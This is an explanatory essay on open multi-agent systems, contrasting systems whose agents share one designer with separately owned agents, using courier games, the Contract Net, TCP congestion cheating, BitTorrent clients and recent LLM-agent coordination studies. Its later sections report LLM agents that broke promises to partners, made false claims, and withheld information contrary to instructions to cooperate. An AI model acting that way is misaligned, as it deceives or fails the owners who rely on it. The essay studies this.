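# Open multi-agent systems: why behaviour cannot be imposed by design, and how assumed rationality stands in for trust

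## Systems built by one designer and systems of separately designed agents

A multi-agent system consists of several programs that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Researchers began to build such systems in the late 1970s, mainly to spread one hard problem over many computers. Researchers later studied systems whose programs belong to different people and companies with their own aims. A designer who builds every program can make them all cooperate, but nobody can do this when the programs come from many sources. The people who run such a system have to get good behaviour some other way.

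An *agent* is a program that chooses its own actions on behalf of an *owner*, the person or organisation whose goals it serves and who can choose or change it. The *system designer* sets the rules by which agents interact. In a *one-designer system*, the same party also designs all the agents; the older literature calls the study of these systems distributed problem solving. In an *open system*, agents with different owners and unknown designs can enter and leave. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Consenting Agents* (1994) gives handheld organisers as an example of an open system. One person's device comes from IBM and another's from Apple, and the two devices must agree on a meeting time, each acting in its own user's interest.

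### Protocols, strategies and equilibrium

Suppose two courier firms serve the same city, and each has an agent that plans the route of its van. Every morning each firm has one parcel that the other firm's van could deliver with a short detour. The detour costs the van that makes it 1 unit and saves the other firm 3. The *protocol*, meaning the public rules that say which actions an agent may take and what follows from them, is that both agents answer "carry" or "refuse" at the same moment. A *strategy* is an agent's private plan for which of these actions to take in each situation: always carry, say, or carry only if the other firm carried yesterday. *Utility* is a number that represents how much an agent, on its owner's behalf, prefers an outcome. Here it is simply the units saved minus the units spent, with firm A's number first:

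| | B carries | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives an agent the highest utility it can get against what the other agent does. If B carries, A gets 3 by refusing and 2 by carrying. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −1 by carrying. Refusing is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing its own alone. On a single morning the only equilibrium is that both refuse and both get 0, although 2 each was on offer. (If the firms expect to meet every morning for years, other equilibria appear, because a refusal today can cost something tomorrow.)

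If firm A buys firm B, the new owner cares about the sum of the two numbers, which is 4 if both vans carry, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. It writes "carry" into both programs, which removes the difficulty. The streets, parcels and detours have not changed, only that a single party can now write both programs and wants the same thing from each.

### A task's path through the Contract Net

The best-known protocol for one-designer systems is the Contract Net, which Smith and Davis applied in the early 1980s to setting up a network of sensors. Durfee describes the whole job in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* (1999). One agent receives the task of watching a large area for moving vehicles. It knows how to run the whole operation, but its sensors cover only part of the area, so it divides the area and looks for other agents to take the pieces. This agent acts as the manager for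 the length of the job.

The manager announces each piece. The announcement states which agents are eligible (those with the right type of sensor in the right place), outlines the task so that agents can judge how well they would do it, and lists what a bid must contain. The manager can send it to one agent it already knows, to a selected group, or to everyone on the network. Eligible agents compare the description with their own position and workload and send back bids. The manager then awards the piece to the best bidder, or to several. A contractor may split its piece further and become a manager itself. When the work is finished, contractors send the results back to their managers, and the first manager puts them together.

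If no bids come in, the manager can repeat the announcement later, though repeating it too often clogs the network. It can also relax the eligibility conditions, accepting a worse sensor sooner instead of a better one later, or divide the task differently. When work is plentiful and workers are scarce, some systems reverse the procedure, so that idle agents announce that they are free and managers bid for them with waiting tasks.

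No agent in this procedure considers what it stands to gain. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), note that an eligible agent gives an honest estimate of how well it would perform, and that no payment changes hands. This works because the agents share the same interests. If every agent wants the best map of the area, a bid only conveys information, and an agent that exaggerated would win work it does badly and spoil a map it wants too. The agent doesn't have to reason this out, because its designer wrote it to bid honestly and it is *obedient*, meaning that it follows the prescribed strategy whether or not it benefits from doing so. If a second owner's sensor joins the network, honest bidding can no longer be assumed, since that owner may prefer to save the battery for its own jobs and can do so by bidding low.

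The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, another much-studied system of the period, starts with the sensor network already in place. Each node turns its own readings into a local map of vehicle movements, and the nodes exchange partial results until they have a map of the whole area. They could send all their raw data to one central computer, but Durfee explains that this could take an enormous amount of needless communication. The researchers mostly measured how long the network took to reach a correct map. They made the task harder with lost messages, noisy data and broken nodes, but the nodes' goals stayed fixed.

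### Three proposed marks, and the cases that strain them

The difference between systems built by one designer and open systems is harder to state than it looks. Durfee and Rosenschein examined three proposals for what distinguishes the first kind: benevolent agents, common goals, and a central designer.

A benevolent agent wants to help the others whenever it can. Some writers use the word for an agent that accepts every request for help, others for agents whose goals coincide or at least do not conflict. Accepting every request does not always serve a shared goal. In the Contract Net, a well-placed agent may already be busy with a trivial job that any agent could have done when an important one comes up. An agent that shared the manager's goal and had a little more foresight would have turned the trivial job down. Benevolence in either sense is a motive and does not ensure that agents help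 effectively. Durfee and Rosenschein compare its effects to those of people who get in each other's way while trying to be helpful.

Common goals would explain the benevolence, but it is hard to say how much the agents must have in common. Agents that meet for a competition all want it to take place, but each wants a different winner. Durfee and Rosenschein add a case from labour relations. In Katia Sycara's PERSUADER system, agents represent opposing sides in a contract negotiation. They all want to reach a contract but rank the possible contracts very differently. Durfee and Rosenschein leave open whether this counts as distributed problem solving. A reasonable answer in terms of utility is that agents have a common goal, in the sense that matters here, if they rank all the outcomes alike. The contestants agree only that any contest is better than none. Similarly, the two courier firms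 both prefer the morning when both vans carry to the morning when neither does, yet each still refuses.

The third proposal, a central designer, is meant to cover the other two, because a designer who wants the parts to work as a whole will give them common goals and make them helpful. This is likely but not certain, since a programmer can write both sides of a contest, and Sycara's system had one creator but parties with opposed preferences.

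*Social laws*, which are constraints that every agent in a society is designed to obey, are a more awkward case for this third mark. For example, all delivery robots in a city might keep to the right and give way at crossings because a common authority requires this of anyone who builds one. The robots might otherwise differ, since they come and go, belong to different firms, and have their own plans. Durfee and Rosenschein ask whether the common laws make this a one-designer system or whether the coming and going of very different agents makes it an open one. They conclude that the classification is arbitrary until someone specifies which features of the agents the common designer must dictate.

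The case is easier if we classify each behaviour separately instead of the whole society. The robots behave like parts of a single system in keeping to the side of the road the authority imposed, but like separately designed agents in where they go, which it did not impose. Even the side of the road is imposed only if owners cannot put robots on the street that ignore the law. If they can, the law is just another public rule, and the authority needs some reason to expect owners to follow it.

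Durfee and Rosenschein's last difficulty is that an observer who sees only the agents' behaviour cannot tell a system built by one designer from a system of separately designed agents. Agents with one designer and one goal can still look like rivals if they flood each other with useless messages or send information that draws a neighbour away to unimportant work. Self-interested agents can look friendly when they have something to trade. To tell the systems apart, the observer has to look inside the agents or find out how they came to be built.

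For that reason Durfee and Rosenschein also suggest treating the two labels as names for kinds of research, which two lines of work on planning illustrate. In partial global planning, agents build plans locally, tell each other about them and adjust. Researchers working on this method asked how it copes with failed agents and late messages. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein studied agents that do much the same, but ignored failures and delays and asked what happens when an agent is insincere about its plans to steer the result. Research on one-designer systems holds the agents fixed and varies their environment, while research on separately designed agents lets the agents vary and looks for conditions under which the group still has some wanted property, such as honesty.

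In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met and whose design it does not know. An example is a group of rescue robots from five laboratories sent to the same collapsed building. The agents are benevolent and share a goal, even though they have no central designer and nobody has divided the work beforehand. The only difficulty is working out what the others will do.

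Current systems are getting better at a closely related problem, zero-shot coordination, in which an agent plays a cooperative game with partners it did not train with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested agents on three such games. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, the coding agents scored below specialised methods when playing with copies of themselves, but did significantly better than those methods with an unfamiliar partner, a bot known as Will-Hanabi. Only the most capable models reached the best results in the study. Separately designed agents can therefore cooperate to some extent when they share a goal, as they do in a game with a single common score, but agents acting for different firms usually do not share one.

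### From benevolent agents to imposed behaviour

The first researchers' agents were computers they had programmed themselves, so they naturally expected the agents to do as they were told. This assumption got a name only when some people dropped it. Rosenschein's group says, on a Hebrew University page about the early work there, that it coined the term "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems, which were assumed to share a common interest. The first paper on the group's list is "Deals among Rational Agents", which Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth presented in Los Angeles in August 1985. It extended the field to agents that serve their own interests and reach agreements because each side gains from them.

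Economics and game theory had for decades studied individuals who can't be counted on to share, agree and be honest, and Durfee and Rosenschein describe the new research on separately designed agents as borrowing its starting point from there. Researchers needed another assumption to replace cooperation, so they assumed that each agent is rational, which means roughly that it tries to do as well as it can by its own standards.

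By 1994 Rosenschein and Zlotkin were describing the contrast as a difference in power over the agents. In distributed problem solving, they write, a single body can directly influence the preferences of all the agents at design time. A researcher who finds a way of acting that benefits the whole group "can impose this behavior on all the agents" while building them. When the agents have separate designers, a researcher can only shape the environment so that selfish agents have a motive to act in the desired way. Like Durfee and Rosenschein, they present the two approaches as research agendas and warn against using them to describe running systems.

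This version of the contrast has held up better than the three marks. It depends on whether anybody can change all the programs, not on whether the agents are nice or how far their goals overlap. Companies now face the same question with *LLM agents*, whose decisions come from a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents have. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system on its own authority. In the second, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can change every part of the system on its own authority. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

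The old and new divisions do not quite match. A company in the first tier has rarely built the model its agents run on, and may know little about how that model reaches its decisions. But as the owner, it can replace the model, rewrite the instructions, and decide which tools each agent can use and what the agents can see of each other's work.

### Why common design does not guarantee coordination

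A designer who can impose behaviour must still work out which behaviour to impose. Durfee distinguishes two things that a group needs: its members must want to work together, and they must know how. Designers who build every agent in a system mostly take the first for granted and work on the second. Suppose, in a variation on the couriers, that two agents of one owner have to meet at either the north depot or the south depot, cannot talk, and each get 1 if they pick the same place and 0 otherwise. Both going north and both going south are equilibria. Although the agents' goals agree perfectly, they miss each other half the time if each picks at random. A designer who foresees the problem can write "north" into both programs, but nobody can foresee every such choice in a task with thousands of them.

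*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of LLM agents that work for one user on one task. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 recurring kinds. Some of the systems improved when the researchers reorganised the team but kept the same model, so the model's ability cannot explain all of the failures. However, the models are now old, and the failure rates include both bad teamwork and tasks that a single agent would also have failed.

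*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with two on the same 652 programming tasks, drawn from twelve open-source libraries. Each task is to add two new features to the same piece of software. The features are compatible, but in most cases the obvious ways of writing them conflict in the code. In one condition, a single agent writes both features. In the other, two agents write one each on separate machines. They see only their own assignment but can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two results and run the tests for both features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone.

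The messages reduced the number of direct clashes between the two pieces of code but did not raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered or sent warnings too late to help. They promised to leave a part of the code alone and then changed it. They also overwrote a partner's work because they believed the two versions would merge. The agents in these pairs all had the same owner and the same model, and none had anything to gain from its partner's failure.

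Later measurements suggest that much of the loss comes from the lack of any organisation. In May 2026 CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, reported success rates of 56% for one agent, 51% for a plain pair, and 61% for a team with a leader, a shared task list and a common scratchpad. With about 650 runs in each condition, the five-point gap between the single agent and the plain pair could almost be chance, but the ten-point gap between the plain pair and the organised team is harder to attribute to chance. *Relic* (2026) compared arrangements on 47 of the tasks, all with the model Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26, a plain pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic's organisational framework, also without a fixed leader, solved 28. On so few tasks the difference between 26 and 28 is not meaningful, but both are about double the plain pair's result.

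Large teams of this kind are now in practical use. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, giving them all the same prompt and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each. The team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run. This is fully a one-designer system, and much of its design went into the organisation around the agents.

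Organisation supplies agents with information, among other things. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) set up cases in which one agent's change to the code affects what a second agent should write. Without a signal about the change, every model scored zero, including frontier models, because the material they were given did not mention the change. Using a more capable model does not solve this problem, because it would lack the same information. With the signal, the frontier models adapted every time and a small model adapted 60% of the time. Checking each agent separately would not have caught the fault, because each had done its own job properly and the fault appeared only when their work was combined.

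Sometimes agents lack a fact they could have learned by asking. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 32 kinds of puzzle into two halves, neither enough to find the answer, and gave the halves to two copies of the same model. The "tax" is the model's average score when one copy sees the whole puzzle, minus the average score when two copies see half each and exchange messages. Messages carried no penalty and the pair had up to fifty exchanges, so two careful agents could have told each other everything and scored as well as one copy that saw the whole puzzle.

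All eleven models in the study did worse with a partner than alone, and the weakest lost about half of their solo success. Sun and colleagues found four recurring lapses in the conversations. An agent states as fact something that is in neither agent's half of the information, or does not ask its partner for the piece it lacks. One agent commits to an answer before the two have compared their information, and the other accepts that answer without checking it. Adding four instructions, one against each lapse, recovered about 38% of the loss, plus or minus 14 points. So a designer can correct some of these habits with a few sentences of instruction, but most of the loss remains.

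The loss shrinks as models improve. In Sun and colleagues' data, weaker models lost more, without exception. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test in which agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held comparatively steady. Letting the agents talk achieved only part of the improvement that came from giving a single policy everything they observed.

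*Worse Together* (2026) tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where each agent served a different person. The scenarios included a clinic whose agents share a calendar and a set of personal assistants that have to place one group order. A single agent serving every user beat the team in all four environments, and in the group orders it met a given user's request about twice as often. The agents in the teams stalled, overrode each other's actions and made false claims. It is unclear how much of the damage comes from conflicting goals, because the comparison changes both the number of agents and the number of people each one serves. The CooperBench pairs also did worse than a single agent, even though they had no conflict of interest.

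In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed all conflict between agents and still found some that did not help. Ten copies of one model work for twenty rounds. Each always has two tasks open, and each task needs four of the hundred pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send information without penalty, and the sender keeps its copy. All ten are told to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate to that end. A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and hands in finished work at once completes about 204 tasks. Copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that figure, o3-mini 50%, and o3, a stronger model than o3-mini, 17%.

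To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request truthfully for the o3 agents, they reached 95% of the ceiling, so they knew how to ask for information and finish a task. When software made the requests and the agents only had to respond, they reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withhold information they could share without any loss to themselves, and they found reasoning to that effect in the agents' private notes. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs and fell to 17% of the ceiling only when the software asked for every missing piece at once, so it seems more likely that it was overwhelmed by requests than that it withheld information.

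General capability did not predict the result across the eight models, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues. A likely reason is that the puzzles have one answer and both partners get the same score for it, whereas each agent in this experiment has its own tally of finished tasks, which sharing does not increase. The instruction included a common goal, but some of the models acted as though only their own tally counted.

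The designer of a Contract Net node wrote the line of code that made it bid honestly, whereas the owner of an LLM agent mostly writes requests in plain language, which the model may or may not act on. For the models that withheld, a small bonus to the sender for each truthful transfer restored much of the cooperation. This is the sort of remedy Rosenschein and Zlotkin had in mind for agents that nobody can program. The owner of all ten agents could also use the older remedy of imposing behaviour in code, outside the model. When software answered every request for the o3 agents, their output rose more than fivefold.

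## Why the designer of an open system controls only the rules

Someone who owns ten agents can change all of them, so they can put software between them that answers every request truthfully. Nobody can do that to an agent someone else owns. Researchers use "open" to mean several different things, and how much control the system designer keeps depends on what makes the system open.

### What "open" can mean

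Dash, Jennings and Parkes (2003), in *Computational-Mechanism Design*, call a system open if its components can enter and leave at will. *Markets and Computation* describes an open system as software spread over many computers and serving different owners with different goals. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons, in *Evolutionary Mechanism Design*, focus more on the components' unknown design. Anyone can connect a program that nobody has certified, so the designer cannot prescribe in advance how every component will behave. "Open" can also suggest that the agents have no common goal.

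On the internet these features usually come together, but a system can have some without the others. The trouble arises when separate owners control their own programs and their goals may conflict. Suppose the city licenses only the two courier firms and makes both publish their agents' code. The table of gains stays the same, each firm still does best by refusing, and neither can rewrite the other's program, so the trouble does not come from free entry or secret designs. By contrast, the rescue robots from five laboratories have different owners and unknown designs, but they want the same thing, so nobody has to give them a reason to help.

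Agents can enter an open system freely, and its designer doesn't know how they were built, which makes their behaviour harder to control. The designer cannot test an agent that has not arrived yet, and an owner who cheats can leave and come back under another name. Publishing an agent's code is of limited help, because the designer can't easily tell whether the agent is running that code.

### The argument, premise by premise

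Dash and colleagues draw the line between protocol and strategy. Sometimes a designer can impose both. But when the agents represent parties with potentially conflicting goals, Dash and colleagues write, "the designer can impose only the protocol". One can set out the reasoning like this:

1. Each owner chooses its agent's program and can change it.
2. An owner's goals may conflict with what the designer wants from the system.
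3. The designer sees the agents' actions, but not the programs that produce them.
4. So the designer can decide which actions to allow and what follows from each, but not which of the allowed actions an agent will take.

If owners could not change the programs, the designer could supply good ones. If the goals never conflicted, owners would install whatever program the designer recommended. Because only actions are visible, the designer also cannot rely on rules about the strategies themselves, such as "only agents that estimate honestly may bid".

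Take the sensor whose owner wants to save its battery and therefore has it bid low for work. A sensor that really is in a bad position also bids low. The manager receives the same message from both, and no rule can treat the two differently on the strength of that message. A record of past behaviour is some help, but a strategy also covers situations that have not come up yet. A courier's agent that has carried parcels for a hundred mornings may be running a program that refuses on the one morning when refusing pays most. (Inspecting or certifying the program would get round this, if it could be done reliably.)

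The designer of an open system cannot guarantee that agents will behave well, though they may do so. The designer can influence them through the protocol, which determines what each action leads to, because an owner who wants good results will take those consequences into account.

### Internet hosts that do not slow down

Computers on the internet, or *hosts*, send data in packets, and the routers between them drop packets when their queues are full. In the mid-1980s, parts of the network suffered *congestion collapse*. Hosts resent lost packets, which added to the load until the links were full and hardly any useful data got through. Van Jacobson remedied this by changing TCP, the protocol that most programs use to send data reliably. *The CoCo-Beholder* (2019), a work on comparing congestion control methods, explains that with this change the hosts control congestion themselves, without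 explicit help from the routers. The sender keeps a *congestion window*, the number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. In the first version to be widely used, the window grows by about one packet per round trip while no packets are lost and halves when one is.

Suppose two hosts share a link that can carry 20 packets per round trip. If both follow the rule, each window climbs to about 10, the link overflows, and both windows drop to 5 and start climbing again, so each host averages about 7.5. If one host instead ignores losses and holds its window at 15, the other can climb only to about 5 before it loses a packet and halves its window, so it averages less than 4. The cheating host roughly doubles its share, minus the packets it loses. A host that keeps raising its rate does even better. MIT's *Preparation for Recitation 14* (2009) explains that the extra packets cause more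 losses, the honest senders cut back further, and the cheating host takes the capacity they give up.

Internet congestion control is the couriers' problem with millions of players. John Nagle, an engineer who worked on early network congestion, warned of it in 1985, before Jacobson's remedy existed. On a link that serves packets in order of arrival, a host gets a larger share by sending more, and Nagle compared the likely result to the ruin of a common pasture. *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* concludes that, in equilibrium, selfish hosts using TCP SACK, a later version of the protocol, would turn congestion control off altogether, and the network would probably collapse.

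*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that receivers can cheat, when for a while it had seemed that only senders could. In slides on this work, Savage and colleagues say that not everyone cheats already because cheating takes both motive and opportunity. A web server could send data too fast but has little motive to. Someone browsing the web would like pages to load faster, but their computer only receives the data, so it appears to have no opportunity.

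A receiver can make a sender transmit faster, because the sender sets its pace by the acknowledgements that come back. The receiver can split the acknowledgement of one packet into many small ones, and under the standard rules of the time each of these enlarged the sender's window as if a whole packet had arrived. It can also acknowledge packets before they arrive, so that the sender underestimates the round-trip time and speeds up. In a trial over a real network, early acknowledgements cut the time to download a web file by about half. In principle, a receiver can drive an ordinary sender as fast as it likes. These attacks worked on any sender that correctly followed the published specification.

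Savage and colleagues also described changes to TCP that would ensure receivers gain nothing from false acknowledgements. They did not try to keep receivers honest. Nagle had similarly suggested that the network serve hosts in turn, so that a host that sent more would only lengthen its own queue.

Owners can also gain without breaking any rule. TCP divides a link roughly equally among connections, and a host may open as many connections as it likes. If a host opens ten and its neighbour opens one, the host can expect about ten elevenths of the link, even though each of its connections slows down exactly as TCP requires. *PCC* (2014), which proposes a new congestion control method, calls parallel connections "a very common selfish practice" and compares the harm its own method does to ordinary traffic with the harm done by bundles of ten connections.

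The TCP case also shows that a published specification can contain both protocol and strategy. The packet format is protocol, because a packet in the wrong format won't be delivered. The instruction to halve the window after a loss is strategy, because it describes what happens inside the host, which the owner controls. In some schemes routers explicitly warn hosts of coming congestion, but the host still decides how to respond. To find out how much of a specification is protocol, a designer has to consider what would happen to an agent that ignored each line.

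### BitTorrent and the strategic client

Peer-to-peer systems, in which users supply each other with files or computing power instead of relying on a central server, had a similar problem from the start. Many users were *free riders*, who used what others supplied without supplying anything themselves. Shneidman and Parkes (2003), in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks*, cite a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which about 70% of the nodes seemed to free-ride. Users could do this without writing a new program, by sharing no files.

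BitTorrent's designer tried to make contributing worthwhile. Users downloading the same file form a *swarm*. Each user's program, or *client*, downloads the pieces it lacks from other users and uploads the pieces it has. Upload capacity is scarce, so the client must choose whom to serve. Every ten seconds it ranks its partners by how fast they have recently sent it data, and it divides most of its capacity equally among the fastest. It also serves a few users at random, which gives newcomers something to trade and sometimes turns up a better partner. The rule is called tit-for-tat, and many people credited it with BitTorrent's success.

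Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tested this belief in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* They first observed more than 300,000 addresses over 48 hours in April 2006 and built a model from the data. In the model, clients gave away far more than tit-for-tat required. Above a certain rate, sending more barely improved a client's chance of getting data in return. Cutting the rate to each partner from 100 kilobytes a second to 15 would reduce that chance by only about 1%, but cutting it from 15 to 10 would reduce it by roughly 40%.

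The researchers then wrote BitTyrant, a client that looks for the threshold. For each partner, it estimates how fast it must send to get data back, and how much it will get. It serves the partners that return the most data for what it sends, until its upload capacity runs out. If a partner has sent data for three rounds in a row, BitTyrant lowers its sending rate to that partner by 10%. If a partner stops, it raises the rate by 20%. BitTyrant follows BitTorrent's protocol throughout, so other clients accept it as an ordinary partner.

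To measure the gain, Piatek and colleagues joined 114 live swarms with two clients at once, BitTyrant and an unmodified copy of Azureus, the most popular client of the time. Both ran at the University of Washington with the same upload limit of 128 kilobytes a second. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast in the median swarm and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms. In twelve swarms the difference was under 10%, perhaps because the few users with the whole file uploaded it too slowly for any strategy to matter.

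The researchers could not use live swarms to test what would happen if everyone switched, so they set up their own on 350 machines of PlanetLab, an international research network. When every client used BitTyrant and still gave away its spare capacity, downloads got faster on average, because the swarm made fuller use of the fast users' capacity earlier. In another run, the fast users withheld any capacity that brought them no benefit. A slow user then needed 733 seconds on average, compared with 314 when nobody held back, and even a user with an upload speed of 100 kilobytes a second needed 190 instead of 108. The file was small and the researchers had scaled most of the speeds down to a tenth, so the exact times mean little, but withholding capacity clearly slowed these users' downloads. Each user still had a reason to use the strategic client whatever the others did.

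BitTorrent's designer controlled the message format and the recommended strategy, but only the message format was binding. In a survey of clients, 2% of the users observed ran the official reference client, while 47% ran Azureus, 20% BitComet and 15% µTorrent.

### Default programs

Neither system collapsed, though, and one could object that owners rarely rewrite their software. "BitTorrent works well today simply because most people use client software as-is," Piatek and colleagues concluded, adding that these people were not trying to cheat. Shneidman and Parkes suggest the same of peer-to-peer systems generally, where enough users may download an obedient client rather than look for a cleverer one.

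*Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* offers an explanation for why senders keep TCP's default settings. If people change a program only when they gain more than some small amount, then in a network with many senders, the gain from a more aggressive setting can be too small for anyone to switch. But the calculation only covers changes to how quickly senders' windows grow. It leaves out a host that stops responding to losses, which stands to gain much more, so it explains at best part of why senders hold back.

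Default programs do protect a system, but only while people keep using them. One capable programmer can change that, because everyone else only has to download the result. *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) reported hundreds of thousands of downloads by August 2007, a few months after the first results were published. Owners may also have motives that the designer never thought of. Volunteers for SETI@home, a project that used home computers for scientific calculations, wanted a better place on a public ranking, so they altered their software to exaggerate how much work they had done, and the scoring system did not stop them.

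Somebody also has to supply the default, and in BitTorrent's case it was mostly someone other than the protocol's designer. The owner of an LLM agent can try a new strategy by changing a sentence in its instructions, which takes far less effort than rewriting a file-sharing client. A designer can rely on defaults where changing them would take effort and gain little, but fewer systems are like that now.

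### Gateways

A designer can also add a gateway, meaning software that every action has to pass through. *Electronic institutions* are platforms of this kind. Agents can act only by sending messages, and the platform rejects any message that the rules do not permit at that point, such as a bid after the auction has closed. This is an advantage over human institutions. *Markets and Computation* points out that computer systems can prevent agents from breaking rules, whereas the law can only penalise people who break them.

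A gateway that enforces the protocol limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent still chooses among them. The gateway can check that a sensor's bid has the right format and arrives on time, but not that the estimate in it is honest. If the city's gateway stopped accepting "refuse" from the couriers, a firm could still avoid the work by answering "carry" every morning and later falsely reporting a flat tyre.

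The same limit applies to the message formats that Reid and colleagues recommend for agents of different organisations. Shared infrastructure can reject a message with a missing field, but a complete message can still mislead when both sides are honest, because they may mean different things by a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised".

A designer could narrow the choice until only one action is left. The designer would then be making the decision, but without the knowledge that made separate agents useful, such as how full each van is or how much battery a sensor has left. Designers can get further where they can control the machinery as well as the messages. Shneidman and Parkes mention auctions that run on special trusted hardware, so that bidders can't alter the program and can choose only its inputs. That makes the problem much easier, but bidders can still enter false figures.

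### Contracts and law

Firms rarely rely on software alone to protect them from each other. They also sign contracts, which courts enforce. Unlike a gateway, a contract binds the owner, who can change the agent's program. A platform could require its members by contract to configure their agents in a certain way, and an owner would then no longer be free to run any program it liked.

How much this restores depends first on who has signed a contract. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, stresses that people who write rules must also follow rules. An organisation has to follow the procedures of contract law, which often require the other side's agreement, and its contracts should respect outside law such as data protection. A system designer can publish a protocol alone but often needs a partner to make a contract, and the owner of an agent that arrives over the open internet may have agreed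 to nothing.

Enforcement is also slow. Reid and colleagues observe that once an agent has made a binding commitment or sent data to another organisation, its owner cannot reverse this alone and has to rely on cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court. These move at the speed of people and legal systems, and agents can do a lot in the meantime. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit cannot deter the agent itself, so someone has to trace the action to a person or company that can be held responsible.

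A contract also has to refer to something that a court or an auditor can establish. "Deliver by Friday" is easy to check, but "Bid your honest estimate" is harder because, as with the two sensors, agents can send the same message for different reasons. Contracts and law are best understood here as an outer layer of rules. They change the consequences of an action, sometimes drastically, but the owner still decides whether to comply.

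### Many owners, few models

The newest objection, which has no counterpart in the early literature, is that a model's developer can influence the behaviour of agents that belong to many different owners. Most companies that deploy LLM agents rent a model from one of a handful of developers instead of training their own, so whatever a developer trains into a model reaches every owner who uses it. Training a model not to lie in negotiations may make thousands of agents with different owners somewhat more honest at once. No author of a file-sharing client had this much influence, because owners who rent a model cannot edit it.

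Agents that share a model behave alike, and even make the same mistakes, but they can still have different interests. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Yet two copies of one model can represent a buyer and a seller, and their owners' instructions will set them against each other. Even when Yadav and colleagues told ten copies of o3 to cooperate for a single owner, the copies mostly kept their information to themselves.

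The model's developer is also usually not the system's designer. The person who runs a marketplace did not decide how the model behaves and may not know which model a visiting agent uses. An agent's owner who dislikes the limits on a model's behaviour can pick another model, or take one with downloadable weights and train it further. Reid and colleagues note that in systems with a common agreement, an organisation cannot see or influence its partners' choice of model unless the agreement makes them disclose it, and without an agreement it has no way to check.

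Of the four objections, this one most weakens the premise that owners choose the programs. Owners choose from a small set of models and then add instructions. If nearly all of them used models from a few developers who had successfully trained in some form of restraint, a designer could reasonably expect most visiting programs to show it. The designer would still depend on those developers' work and on owners continuing to use their models, much as BitTorrent depended on Azureus's developers.

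### Three degrees of common governance

So far, the contrast has been between systems where one party can change all the agents and systems where a party can change only its own. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues set out three tiers that turn this contrast into a scale, ordered by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents are guaranteed to share.

| Tier | Who can change the agents | Who sets the common rules | What trust between the parties rests on |
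|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation can change all of them | The same organisation | Knowing where the agents come from |
| Federated governance | Each organisation can change its own | The members together, or a platform | The shared framework |
| Open environments | Each owner can change its own | Nobody; some owners adopt voluntary standards | Checks on each agent, or nothing |

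The argument does not apply under singular governance, where the designer is also the owner. Most current systems are governed this way. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that start extra agents to divide up a job. Agents that dealt with the public mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits.

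Federated governance has two layers. The first is an agreement the members sign, which can cover how they configure their agents, who is liable for damage and how to settle disputes. The second is shared infrastructure, which may enforce message formats, check identities and monitor the whole group for trouble. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a common international framework. Members still choose their agents' strategies, but they have given up part of that choice by signing the agreement. For example, they may have agreed to joint tests in which everyone's agents run together in a trial environment.

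A system's tier does not determine whether its members' interests align. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks that wanted much the same result improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Pricing agents that compete in one online marketplace have also accepted a common set of rules, but they want different results. An "organisation" can be as small as a team, so two departments of one company may be in the position of the courier firms.

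In open environments, no single party controls even the protocol, which the argument assumed was fully under the designer's control. Different groups run identity registries, payment systems and directories of tools, and each agent's owner decides which of them to use. Reid and colleagues see two options for an organisation in these conditions: it can restrict its own agent so tightly that little can go wrong, or it can join others in adopting common standards and deal with agents that do the same. In either case, they advise treating unknown agents as possibly hostile.

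An example from Reid and colleagues suggests that an organisation can enter a tier without noticing, although they say it does so by deciding to operate there. A company sets up an agent to answer its customers, controls everything about it, and expects it to deal with people. Then a customer sends their own agent to argue about a refund, and the company is dealing with a program it did not choose and cannot change.

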